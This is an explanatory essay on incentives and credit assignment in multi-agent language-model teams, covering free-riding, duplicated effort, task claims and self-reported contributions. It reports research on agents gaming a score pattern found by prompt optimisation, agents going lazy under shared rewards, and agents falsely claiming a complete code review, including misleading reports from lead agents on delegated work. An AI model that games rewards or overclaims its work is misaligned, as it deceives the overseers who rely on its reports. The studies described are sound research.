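A sponsor who must balance the budget can sometimes use risk to motivate helpers instead. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one agent when output is low. In the example, if the total is only 5, a coin toss could decide which helper pays a large fine and which one receives the fine along with the 5. The average payment is still 2.5 each, but a helper who dislikes risk may work to avoid the toss. The risk would not affect a program that learns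 to maximise its average reward.

In training, where rewards don't have to balance, a designer can give A and B the total of 10 each, so each gains 5 from work that costs 3. Where rewards are limited, the obstacle remains only because effort is hidden. If the sponsor could see who worked, it could pay each worker the 5 they added, and the payments would balance.

### Waiting for someone else to go

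Helpers can also fail to act when one of them would be enough. Suppose the recipient needs only medicine, any helper can bring it at a cost of 1, and every helper receives the full 10 if it arrives. If nobody else is going, A should go, because 10 − 1 is more than 0. If B is going, A does better by staying home and collecting 10 instead of 9.

Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In Holmström's problem with two helpers, being idle was better whatever the other did, but in the volunteer's dilemma the better choice depends on what the others do, and everyone loses if everyone waits. Diekmann connects the dilemma with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968.

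It is an equilibrium for one helper to go while the rest stay at home, but helpers who cannot communicate may not know which of them should go. If they all behave alike, there is only one equilibrium, as *Let George Do It* explains, and in it each helper goes with the same probability. Write b for the benefit to each helper if the medicine arrives, c for the cost of going, n for the number of helpers and q for the probability that a helper stays at home. A helper who goes gets b − c. One who stays gets b unless the other n − 1 all stay too. In equilibrium, the two choices are equally good:

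b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

The probability that nobody goes is therefore

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, this gives the following results:

| Helpers | Chance that each one goes | Chance that nobody goes | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 8.1 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 7.6 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 7.0 |
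| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 6.7 |

Adding helpers makes the recipient less likely to get the medicine, because each helper relies more on the others. The chance that nobody goes approaches c/b, which is 10% here. If the trip cost 5, that chance would be 25% with two helpers and rise towards 50% as more were added. Total value also falls because more than one helper often goes.

A difference reward that holds the other helpers' actions fixed leads to the same equilibrium, because A's average credit for going is 10qⁿ⁻¹, which equals its cost of 1 at the same value of q. As with duplicate deliveries, the helpers can't work out from the reward which of them should go.

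*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* suggests making failure more damaging. If each of ten helpers lost 10 whenever the medicine failed to arrive, the chance of failure would drop from 7.7% to 3.6%, but more helpers would make unnecessary trips. Putting one helper in charge works better, since it guarantees the delivery in this example with a total loss of only 1.

Experiments with people have not clearly confirmed that larger groups fail more often. Programs that learn together may also settle into fixed roles, with one always going and the others always staying. The calculation probably fits copies of one language model better, since copies with the same instructions and information differ little.

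### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether language models will pay for work that mainly protects another agent. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible score, and one is secretly unsafe. The game has four steps:

1. Each agent reads its own case.
2. It then either answers an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in the *other* agent's case.
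3. An agent that paid for this check can post an anonymous warning.
4. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. The correct choice is the highest-scoring safe option, which earns 0.15. If both agents choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

If a warning is the only way to choose correctly, and both agents use warnings properly, each gets 0.55 when both check and 0.35 when neither does. An agent that checks alone gets −0.10, and its partner gets 0.50. The team reward therefore requires both checks, and an agent should check only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will.

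Holmström's problem appears when checking takes more away from an agent's reward. If it takes away 0.20, each agent gets 0.45 when both check, which is still better than the 0.35 each gets when neither does. But an agent that stops while the other continues gets 0.50, so neither has a reason to keep checking.

Malenfant isolated this incentive by scripting the partner to check and use warnings correctly. The team reward was then worth 1 in total, and the tested model's share of it, α, varied. Checking earned the model α but cost it the price k plus the 0.35 it could have earned from the easy question. The model should therefore be indifferent when

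α* = 0.35 + k.

At a price of 0.10, a model that maximizes only its own reward should check only when its share of the reward is above 45%. When its share is smaller, checking would still benefit the team, because it secures a reward of 1 at a cost of 0.45.

Malenfant tried 67 combinations of price and share, with 45 decisions for each. For each of the nine prices, he estimated the share at which a model checked half the time and compared that share with the prediction.

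| Model | Average error in the predicted boundary | Checks made when checking lowered the model's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | No boundary | 97.9% |

Muse and Fable checked more than half the time in every combination, so Malenfant could not estimate a boundary for them. Opus's small error is somewhat misleading because it checked only 14.8% of the time when its share was 0.05 below the boundary, but almost half the time across all shares below the boundary.

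All five models answered at least 99.7% of the questions about the payoffs correctly, so those that checked at a loss had not misunderstood them. In one case where checking lowered its payoff by 0.05, Fable wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Malenfant treats these explanations as evidence of the rules the models state, not of how they decide.

A model that helps at a loss in this test may still be a poor helper in the full game. With a partner running the same model and a price of 0.10, Fable checked 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded. More than half of its outputs also broke the game's format rules. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked at a private loss in this test, but it always checked in the full game, and its teams always succeeded.

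Group size affected the models differently. In larger groups, the team succeeds only if every member checks one other member's case. Opus checked 90% of the time in groups of two but only 14.7% of the time in groups of ten, where Sol checked 96% of the time. Opus's drop is consistent with the incentives, because checking in a group of ten is worthwhile only if each of the others is about 99% likely to check. But the experiment does not establish that the incentives caused the drop.

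### Success without checking

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method that improves a model's instructions. The model reads scored records of its own games and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score better. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which it paid for a check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The highest-scoring option in the game was always the unsafe one. All three sets of instructions that GEPA found for Muse exploited this pattern by telling it to avoid that option and choose the next one. An agent that does this can also answer the easy question, so it can earn up to 1.00, compared with 0.55 when both agents pay for checks.

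To confirm this, Malenfant kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the scores, team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-scoring option was unsafe, it fell to 0%, because the highest-scoring option was now correct and Muse was following instructions to avoid it. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time in the first version and 100% in the second.

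The problem was that the training games never included a situation in which checks mattered. Muse wasn't free-riding on its partner's checks, since neither agent needed them while the pattern held. A difference reward would not have prevented the shortcut, because it gives no credit for a check that changes nothing.

Malenfant's method CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) supplies those situations. For each pair of cases, it creates four versions with identical visible text, in which either of the two highest-scoring options in each case can be unsafe. No rule based on the visible text can be right in all four. CREDIT then replays each version with and without an agent's check and calculates the check's net value:

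net value = score with the check − best score without it.

Both scores include costs and any reward for the easy question. The agent's credit is the lowest net value across the four versions, or zero if that is negative. The agent also gets no credit if it fails to check in any version. This resembles a difference reward whose baseline is the agent's best alternative rather than doing nothing.

A useful check may earn nothing at first if the partner ignores the warning. CREDIT therefore separately improves the instructions for checking, for warning and for using warnings before it improves them together. GEPA still proposes the instructions, but CREDIT selects which to keep based on both the game score and the credit.

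With CREDIT, Muse and Opus checked every time and their teams always succeeded, whichever pattern the game used. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time because the agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

Muse and Opus also kept running useless checks. When the lowest-scoring option was unsafe, a check beat the best alternative in only 7.3% of Muse's opportunities and none of Opus's. During training, CREDIT rewarded checks for making a difference, but these models learned to check every time rather than only when it would help.

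Taking the lowest net value can also give too little credit. Suppose a check reduces value by 1 and prevents a loss of 10 in one of two equally likely versions. Its net value is 9 in that version and −1 in the other, for an average of 4, but CREDIT would give it no credit. Most safety checks find nothing most of the time, so a designer using CREDIT for them may prefer an average.

Malenfant's paper is a preprint about a highly simplified game. The models saw the payoffs in writing, each case had exactly one unsafe option, and warnings followed a fixed format. CREDIT also needs a designer who can construct alternative versions of a situation and replay them, which is much harder outside a game. Malenfant tested CREDIT on five models with three sets of instructions each, so these results are weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

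### Lazy agents in trained teams

Agents can stop contributing even when effort doesn't reduce their reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns working on mathematics problems. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions, and training rewards every turn according to the final answer. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply, because the agents don't divide a fixed sum and neither is penalized for effort. Yet the reasoning agent often learned to send blank messages or repeat what the planning agent had written.

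Zhang and colleagues measured this laziness by blocking the model's attention to one message and seeing how much its predictions for the next message changed. A smaller change meant the message had less influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the reasoning agent's influence eventually fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

The team also performed worse than a single agent trained on the same final-answer reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA averaged 52.0% across seven mathematics tests, while the single agent averaged 55.1%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses reduced the imbalance but raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 74.4% to 75.6%.

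Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. If two conversations both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the shorter conversation's turns more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so this weighting made lazy behavior more common.

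Their explanation is less convincing for wrong answers. They claim that training penalises the shorter conversation less, but the same division should make its penalty per turn larger. The bias towards short conversations therefore depends on how often those conversations succeed.

The Dr. MAMR method makes three changes. It stops dividing by the number of turns, and it adds a reward for messages that influence the next one, averaged over similar messages from different attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

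Zhang and colleagues removed one change at a time to see which mattered. The figures are percentages of problems solved by the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 62.5 | 52.3 |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| No reward for influence | 52.5 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 57.5 | 50.6 |

Each change seems to help, and the reward for influence matters most in these two tests. With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence rose during training. The team averaged 58.4% across all seven tests and now did better than the single agent.

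Influence is still a poor measure of help. A message that misleads the other agent may influence it more than one that confirms a correct step. Dr. MAMR also rewards correct answers, which should limit this problem, but the designer must choose how to weight each reward. CCPO avoids this by comparing the score of the final answer with and without the other agent's message.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding among the recurring failures of language-model teams with shared rewards. It also describes a risk of rewarding participation directly. A coordinating agent that gets a bonus for running several agents in parallel may start agents that do no useful work. The training method for Kimi, a family of language models, counters this by also rewarding the completion of subtasks.

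Lazy partners can also distort what the other agents learn. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) considers two agents that each need to go to a different switch. If each waits to see which switch the other chooses, both can get stuck. If one is lazy, the other may learn to do the lazy agent's work as well. The method uses a language model to judge each agent's progress as if its teammate will make the best possible move. This rewards each agent for doing its own part whatever its teammate does, so it has less reason to wait or to cover for a lazy teammate. But if the teammate never learns to do its part, that part won't get done.

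## Duplicated effort on the same need

Helpers who are all willing to work can still waste effort by doing the same job. In the running example, A and B can each bring the medicine, worth 10, or the meal, worth 4. Either job takes a helper 1 unit of effort, so effort does not affect the choice between them, and the calculations leave it out at first. The recipient's welfare is highest, at 14, when one helper brings the medicine and the other brings the meal.

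Suppose the designer splits the value of each need equally among the helpers who meet it, as the Shapley value also does here. The table compares this rule with the credit that a difference reward gives.

| A brings, B brings | Recipient's welfare | Equal split (A, B) | Difference reward (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, medicine | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Medicine, meal | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| Meal, medicine | 14 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
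| Meal, meal | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Under the equal split, each helper gets a larger reward for bringing medicine, whatever the other brings. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B also brings medicine, and 10 instead of 2 if B brings the meal. Both helpers therefore bring medicine, and the recipient goes without a meal. Even if they start with different jobs, the helper bringing the meal gains 1 by switching to medicine, while the recipient loses 4. The helper gains by switching because half the value of the medicine is more than the whole value of the meal. If the meal were worth 6, one helper would bring medicine and the other would bring the meal.

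With difference rewards, a helper who brings a second dose earns 0 but would earn 4 by bringing the meal instead. The only stable outcomes are the two in which the helpers do different jobs.

### Two good outcomes and no way to choose

A and B may still reach neither of these outcomes if they choose at the same time and cannot communicate, because neither knows which of them should bring the meal.

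Suppose each helper brings the medicine with probability p. A's medicine matters only if B has brought the meal, so its average credit is 10(1 − p). A's meal matters only if B has brought the medicine, so its average credit is 4p. The two are equal when p = 5/7. Above that value the meal earns more credit, and below it the medicine does, so 5/7 is the only stable probability for two helpers who behave alike.

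| Outcome | Probability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both bring medicine | 25/49, or 51% | 10 |
| One of each | 20/49, or 41% | 14 |
| Both bring the meal | 4/49, or 8% | 4 |

They duplicate each other's work 59% of the time, and average welfare is 11.1.

A different reward would not help if both helpers use the same probability and choose independently. Average welfare is then 10[1 − (1 − p)²] + 4(1 − p²), which is highest at p = 5/7, and the difference reward already leads them to that probability. They still lose 2.9 points because they don't coordinate. The loss can be greater in larger groups. If ten helpers each pick one of ten equally valuable needs at random, about 35% of the needs go unmet.

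Helpers who face the same needs every day can do better by keeping their jobs after a day on which they did different ones, and choosing again after a day on which they chose the same one. On average they collide on 1.45 days before settling, and the recipient loses 7 points in total. But this works only if their choices are partly random and independent. Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same input will collide every day.

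### How bad a stable outcome can be

Helpers can also get stuck at a poor outcome without a tie. Suppose B can carry only medicine, and A is already bringing it. B would add nothing by bringing a second dose, so it stays at home. A would lower welfare from 10 to 4 by switching to the meal, so it doesn't switch. Welfare stays at 10, although it would be 14 if A brought the meal and B the medicine. If the meal were also worth 10, they could be stuck at half the best possible welfare.

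Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that, under certain conditions, no stable outcome is worse than this. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate the result: every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total, apart from a correction term that depends on how value is measured. The correction disappears if extra help never lowers the total, as is the case when costs are left out. The other conditions are:

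- *Diminishing returns*: a helper adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one it contains.
- Each helper's reward is at least what the total would lose without it.
- The rewards add up to no more than the total.

The equal split and the difference reward meet these conditions in the two-need game. The proof for difference rewards has four steps. W(S) is welfare at the stable outcome, and W(O) is the best possible welfare.

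1. Imagine that every helper keeps doing its job in S, while a double of each helper does that helper's job in O. Extra help does no harm, so welfare is at least W(O).
2. Add the doubles one at a time. By diminishing returns, each adds no more than its helper would add by leaving its own job in S and doing the one in O, while the others stay where they are.
3. Because S is stable, that is no more than the helper's present difference reward.
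4. By diminishing returns again, the difference rewards add up to at most W(S). The doubles therefore add at most W(S), so W(O) ≤ 2W(S).

The steps also hold on average when helpers choose at random. The helpers who brought medicine with probability 5/7 achieved 80% of the best welfare, well above the guarantee. The equal split achieved 71%, but it can fall close to half with more helpers. If one need is worth 100 and 99 others are worth 0.99 each, 100 helpers all choose the first need, because a hundredth of its value is 1, more than any other need offers. Together they produce 100, when they could have produced 198.

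The guarantee fails for jointly necessary help, such as lifting the crate, because it does not have diminishing returns.

*Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) covers problems in which a designer sets each agent's reward so that agents who choose for themselves will share out resources well. The two-need game shows why the designer may face a trade-off. Difference rewards always make the best outcome stable, but they pay nothing for duplicate doses. The equal split pays out exactly the benefit, but it may not make the best outcome stable.

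A designer can also get the right result by deliberately misallocating credit. In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) examine two common complaints about science, that some questions attract too much credit and that some researchers get more than their share. In their model, researchers choose projects in order to earn credit. If each project's credit is proportional to its importance and the researchers who succeed split it equally, their choices are generally not the best for the community. They show that either kind of misallocation can make the community more productive.

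Both work in the running example. If the designer pays 6 for the meal instead of 4, a helper prefers that to half of the 10 for medicine, so the helpers do different jobs. Alternatively, the designer can announce that A will get 70% of any value the two share. A then does best by bringing medicine whatever B does, and B brings the meal for 4 because it would get only 3 for bringing medicine too. This second rule also breaks the tie by treating A and B differently, although B always gets the less valuable job. The helpers don't end up sharing a need, so the designer never has to pay the unequal shares, and the payments of 10 and 4 exactly match the benefit.

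In an unreviewed report on the same model, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) add a penalty to represent researchers' dislike of the risk that someone else will publish first. This dislike can reduce duplicated work. When researchers are identical, it raises the welfare guaranteed in a stable outcome from half of the best possible to more than two-thirds.

### Breaking the tie

The simplest way to break the tie is to have the helpers choose in turn. If B can see that A has chosen the medicine, B earns 0 for a second dose and 4 for the meal, so it brings the meal. But taking turns only works with a suitable reward. Under the equal split, B would still choose the medicine after seeing A choose it, because its share would be 5 and the meal would earn it only 4. Taking turns is also slow when there are many helpers.

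Giving the helpers different roles avoids the wait. If A is told to look for medical needs first and B to look for food, they do different jobs without communicating. But both roles may be wrong on a day when the recipient needs two kinds of medicine and no food.

A coordinator who assigns the jobs can take such differences into account, and can also consider how reliable each helper is. Suppose A delivers successfully 70% of the time and B 90%. If A has the medicine and B the meal, average welfare is 7 + 3.6 = 10.6. Swapping jobs would raise it to 9 + 2.8 = 11.8, but neither helper gains by moving alone. A coordinator who knows their success rates can give B the medicine and A the meal from the start.

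*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (de Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) compared language models with a simple rule in a simulated rescue, where agents carried water, food and medicine through a building to victims with different needs. Every agent knew where everyone was, and after each action it broadcast a message about what it had done or planned to do. Under the rule, an agent skipped any victim whom a closer agent could fully help. Agents following it rescued 34 victims across the test scenarios, while the best of eight language models averaged 28.5 and the worst 20.

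In one run, one of a model's agents kept following the other, so they were in the same room seven times, compared with once under the rule. But duplication does not explain the whole gap, since agents also got lost, repeated themselves endlessly or ended the mission early. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) include mistaken assumptions about what other agents know or will do among the main causes of failure in such teams.

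The remaining remedy is to let helpers *claim* a need before they start working on it. This requires only a list that everyone can read and a rule for who wins when two helpers claim the same need, with no coordinator or fixed order. Teams of language models that write software already use such lists.

### Claims among language-model agents

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 show how well claims work. The agents in all three followed written instructions and had no individual rewards, so the projects cannot show whether difference rewards would reduce duplication.

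In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 20 small programming tasks to teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The researchers assigned the tasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents claim them in the other. They divided a single agent's completion time by the team's, so a figure above 1 means the team was faster.

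| | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents claimed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that claimed their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their agents edited the same files at once, replaced one another's finished work and started tasks before the prerequisites were ready. The comparison probably makes these teams look faster than they were, because only they ran out of time. They needed 91 retries, and the analysis left out the runs that never finished.

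In the first round of one run, all three agents claimed task 1, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Each agent received the list of tasks and owners at the start of the round, and they all answered at the same time, so none could have seen another's claim. This is the same problem A and B faced when choosing at the same moment.

Assigning tasks in advance had a drawback too. Teams waited longer for their slowest agent because a faster one could not take over its tasks. A good division of labour also helps little when tasks have to follow one another. In the most sequential version, where 16 of the 20 tasks formed a chain, teams with assigned tasks were only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). In another run, an agent with nothing left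 to do kept offering to help and congratulating its teammate.

The AI company Anthropic tried a larger team in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to add the same file, the version-control software accepted the first agent's file and made the second agent pick another task.

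This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, because compiling it was effectively one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, a compiler known to work. The new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow it down from there. Different agents now found different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler handled both, so the agents later had to search for those pairs as well.

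The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a working version of Linux. Carlini's account is an engineer's report with no comparison team, so it does not show how much time the agents lost to duplication or saved by claiming tasks. It does show that helpers can divide up needs only if they can tell them apart. Difference rewards would have given each of the 16 agents zero for fixing the shared bug, but would not have helped any of them find another bug to work on.

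Claiming tasks also doesn't stop agents from duplicating code while they work on separate tasks. Carlini found that the agents often wrote new code for things the compiler could already do, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. He gave others jobs such as improving speed or writing documentation.

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, describes a claim system for agents that edit one document together. The document is a *conflict-free replicated data type*, which means that each agent can edit its own copy and all the copies eventually become identical. An agent claims a task in four steps:

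1. Find a task with no owner.
2. Write its own name in the owner field.
3. Wait 50 milliseconds for the copies to update, then read the field again.
4. Start work if its name is still there, and otherwise look for another task.

If two agents write their names at the same time, a fixed rule picks the winner, so the copies always end up with the same owner, but they can disagree until the updates arrive. The median update took 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in 20 took more than 200. Suppose B's name wins but takes 200 milliseconds to reach A's copy. After waiting 50 milliseconds, both agents see their own names and start work. A longer wait would make this less likely and would barely lengthen a run, which typically took about a minute.

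For each of six small web-programming tasks, Pugachev ran 50 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents working in sequence and 50 with up to five agents working in parallel. Parallel work ranged from 21.1% faster, for a tic-tac-toe game, to 39.4% slower, for a program that animates algorithms. On the three tasks where parallel work was slower, the agents also wrote 82% to 189% more code, so the extra time may not be due to coordination.

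No edits were lost, but a check of 60 runs found that about 5% to 10% had conflicts in meaning, such as two agents defining the same thing. Pugachev calls this estimate preliminary, and it is hard to reconcile with the accompanying rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Both arrangements used the same shared document and claims, so the trials measure the effect of working in parallel, not how much duplication the claims prevented.

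### Claims that nobody carries out

A claim keeps other helpers away, so it does harm if the helper who made it doesn't do the job. Suppose A claims the medicine but stays home, and B brings the meal because of A's claim. The total value, after subtracting B's cost, is 4 − 1 = 3. Without A's claim, B would have brought the medicine, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9.

Whether A has a reason to avoid such claims depends on the baseline. With fixed others, the designer removes A's claim but leaves B with the meal, so A gets 0 for an abandoned claim and 12 − 3 = 9 for one it carries out. Claiming can raise A's reward and never lowers it, however unlikely A is to deliver. With responding others, the designer assumes that B would have brought the medicine if A had not claimed it. A then gets 3 − 9 = −6 for an abandoned claim and 12 − 9 = 3 for one it carries out. If A delivers with probability q, its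 average reward is 9q − 6, so it should claim only if it is at least two-thirds certain to deliver, which is also the point at which its claim starts to raise total value.

Penalties do not help when a helper crashes or gets stuck, so claims also need an *expiry*, a time after which someone else can take over. A shorter expiry reduces the recipient's wait but causes more unnecessary trips. Suppose A delivers in one hour 70% of the time, takes three hours 20% of the time, and never arrives the other 10%. B always takes one hour. If the claim expires after one hour instead of three, B makes an unnecessary trip in 20% of cases, an average loss of 0.2 points. The recipient gets the medicine one hour sooner when A is slow and two hours sooner when A never arrives, an average of 0.4 hours. The shorter expiry is therefore better if each hour of delay reduces her benefit by more than 0.5 points.

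In CodeCRDT, other agents can take over a claim after 120 seconds. The average parallel run took 69 seconds, so an abandoned claim could more than double a run's length. Carlini mentions no expiry for claims, although one of his agents accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running. If that agent had claimed a task at the time, its claim file would presumably have kept the others off the task until someone deleted the file.

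The teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied had commands for claiming and completing a task, but none for giving one up. In one run, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked on task 5, although the code for tasks 6 to 16 was ready. (An agent can also report a job as done when it isn't, which an expiry does not catch.)

### When a second helper is worth having

Some duplication is useful because helpers can fail. Suppose a successful delivery of medicine is worth 10 points and each delivery has an independent 70% chance of success. The first helper adds 7 points on average. A second adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which is more than the 1 point each delivery uses up. A third would add only 0.63, which is less.

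But the second helper might do more good elsewhere. If nobody is bringing the meal, bringing it adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is more than 2.1. The table gives the best job for each extra helper.

| Helper | Best job | Average welfare added | Worth the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Medicine | 7 | Yes |
| Second | Meal | 2.8 | Yes |
| Third | Second dose of medicine | 2.1 | Yes |
| Fourth | Second meal | 0.84 | No |

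Difference rewards lead to the same choices if helpers decide in turn. A system that allows only one claim per need would turn the third helper away and lose 1.1 points. The designer should instead allow as many claims on each need as are worth the effort.

Sending the backup only after a failure saves effort. If both helpers set out with medicine at once, the average total value is 9.1 − 2 = 7.1. If B waits to hear whether A has succeeded, B makes the trip only 30% of the time, and the average rises to 9.1 − 1.3 = 7.8, provided the delay does no harm. Sending both at once is better if a late dose loses more than a third of its value. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe a compromise used in computing systems such as MapReduce, which splits large calculations among many machines. When part of a calculation runs late, the system also gives it to other machines and uses whichever result arrives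 first.

All these figures depend on the helpers failing independently. Suppose the pharmacy is closed on 20% of days, and each trip succeeds 87.5% of the time on other days. Each helper still succeeds 70% of the time overall, but a second helper now adds only 10 × 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.875, which is less than its trip costs. Two copies of the same language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a designer who wants a useful backup should measure how often both fail on the same task, not just how often each one fails.

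## Self-reported contributions and truthful credit claims

A designer who has a full record of events and can replay them doesn't need to ask the helpers what they contributed. Often the designer has neither. Effort may be hidden, as in Holmström's teams. A helper may also know something nobody else does, such as whether the recipient had already taken a dose when it arrived. And some events happen only once, in places that no simulator covers. The designer then has to rely on *credit claims*, the helpers' own reports of how much they contributed. (These come after the work, unlike the claims that reserve a task in advance.)

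Paying for unchecked claims removes the reason to help. Suppose the designer pays 10 to any helper who reports bringing the medicine. A nets 10 − 1 = 9 by bringing it and 10 by staying at home and sending the report. The false report wastes the payment, and a designer who believes it also won't send B.

### Four kinds of false claim

| False claim | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Work not done | A stayed at home and says it brought the medicine | A record of A's movements |
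| Work done by another | B brought the medicine and A says that A did | A record of who delivered it |
| Work that made no difference | A brought a dose after B's had arrived, and asks for 10 | A comparison with what would have happened without A |
| A rival's work belittled | B brought a good dose and A says it was unusable | Evidence about B's dose, perhaps from the recipient |

The third kind is hard to catch because every fact in the report may be true. A made the trip and delivered a dose, and the recipient recovered. A may not know about B's dose, so an honest helper can make this claim by mistake.

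When helpers divide a fixed sum, each can gain by belittling a rival. This can also happen under a difference reward. For example, if helpers A and B both brought medicine, A can raise its credit from 0 to 10 by persuading the designer that B's dose was unusable.

### How much people and language models exaggerate

The psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly reported in 1979 that when husbands and wives each estimated their own share of household tasks, their estimates tended to add up to more than 100%. One reason is that people remember their own work more easily than their partner's, so this can happen without anyone lying. Scaling the claims down to total 100% recovers the true shares only if everyone exaggerates by the same proportion. If A and B each did half the work, but A claims 50% and B claims 90%, scaling gives A 36% and B 64%.

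In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured a related bias. Two players each chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food had a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result equally. Each player then divided responsibility for the result between itself and its partner, on a scale from 0 to 1. Responsibility meant credit after a harvest and blame after an attack.

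In data from an earlier experiment, 764 people claimed 0.081 more credit for harvests than blame for attacks. For 800 agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 0.031. If such ratings set the payments, a typical person's share of a 10-point gain would be 0.81 points larger than their share of a 10-point loss. The bias appeared even though the players shared each result equally whatever they said, so exaggerating earned them nothing.

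The agents' ratings were also less useful for tracing failures. Among people, the player who had chosen the riskier place took more of the responsibility, and this pattern was stronger after an attack than after a harvest, whereas among the agents it was weaker after an attack. However, Okada and colleagues tested only one model and gave the agents written personalities that set their attitude to risk, so other models may behave differently.

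Agents exaggerate far more when they report on long tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's memory limit. The study leniently counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's searches and commands.

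In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed 76.8%, but their readers knew to look again.

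These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that family of models.

A further 1,200 runs, more directly relevant to teams, required six of the models either to delegate parts of the review to other agents or to do everything themselves. Delegating raised the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a review with helpers was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When a lead agent reports on other agents' work, some of its claims are about work it did not see.

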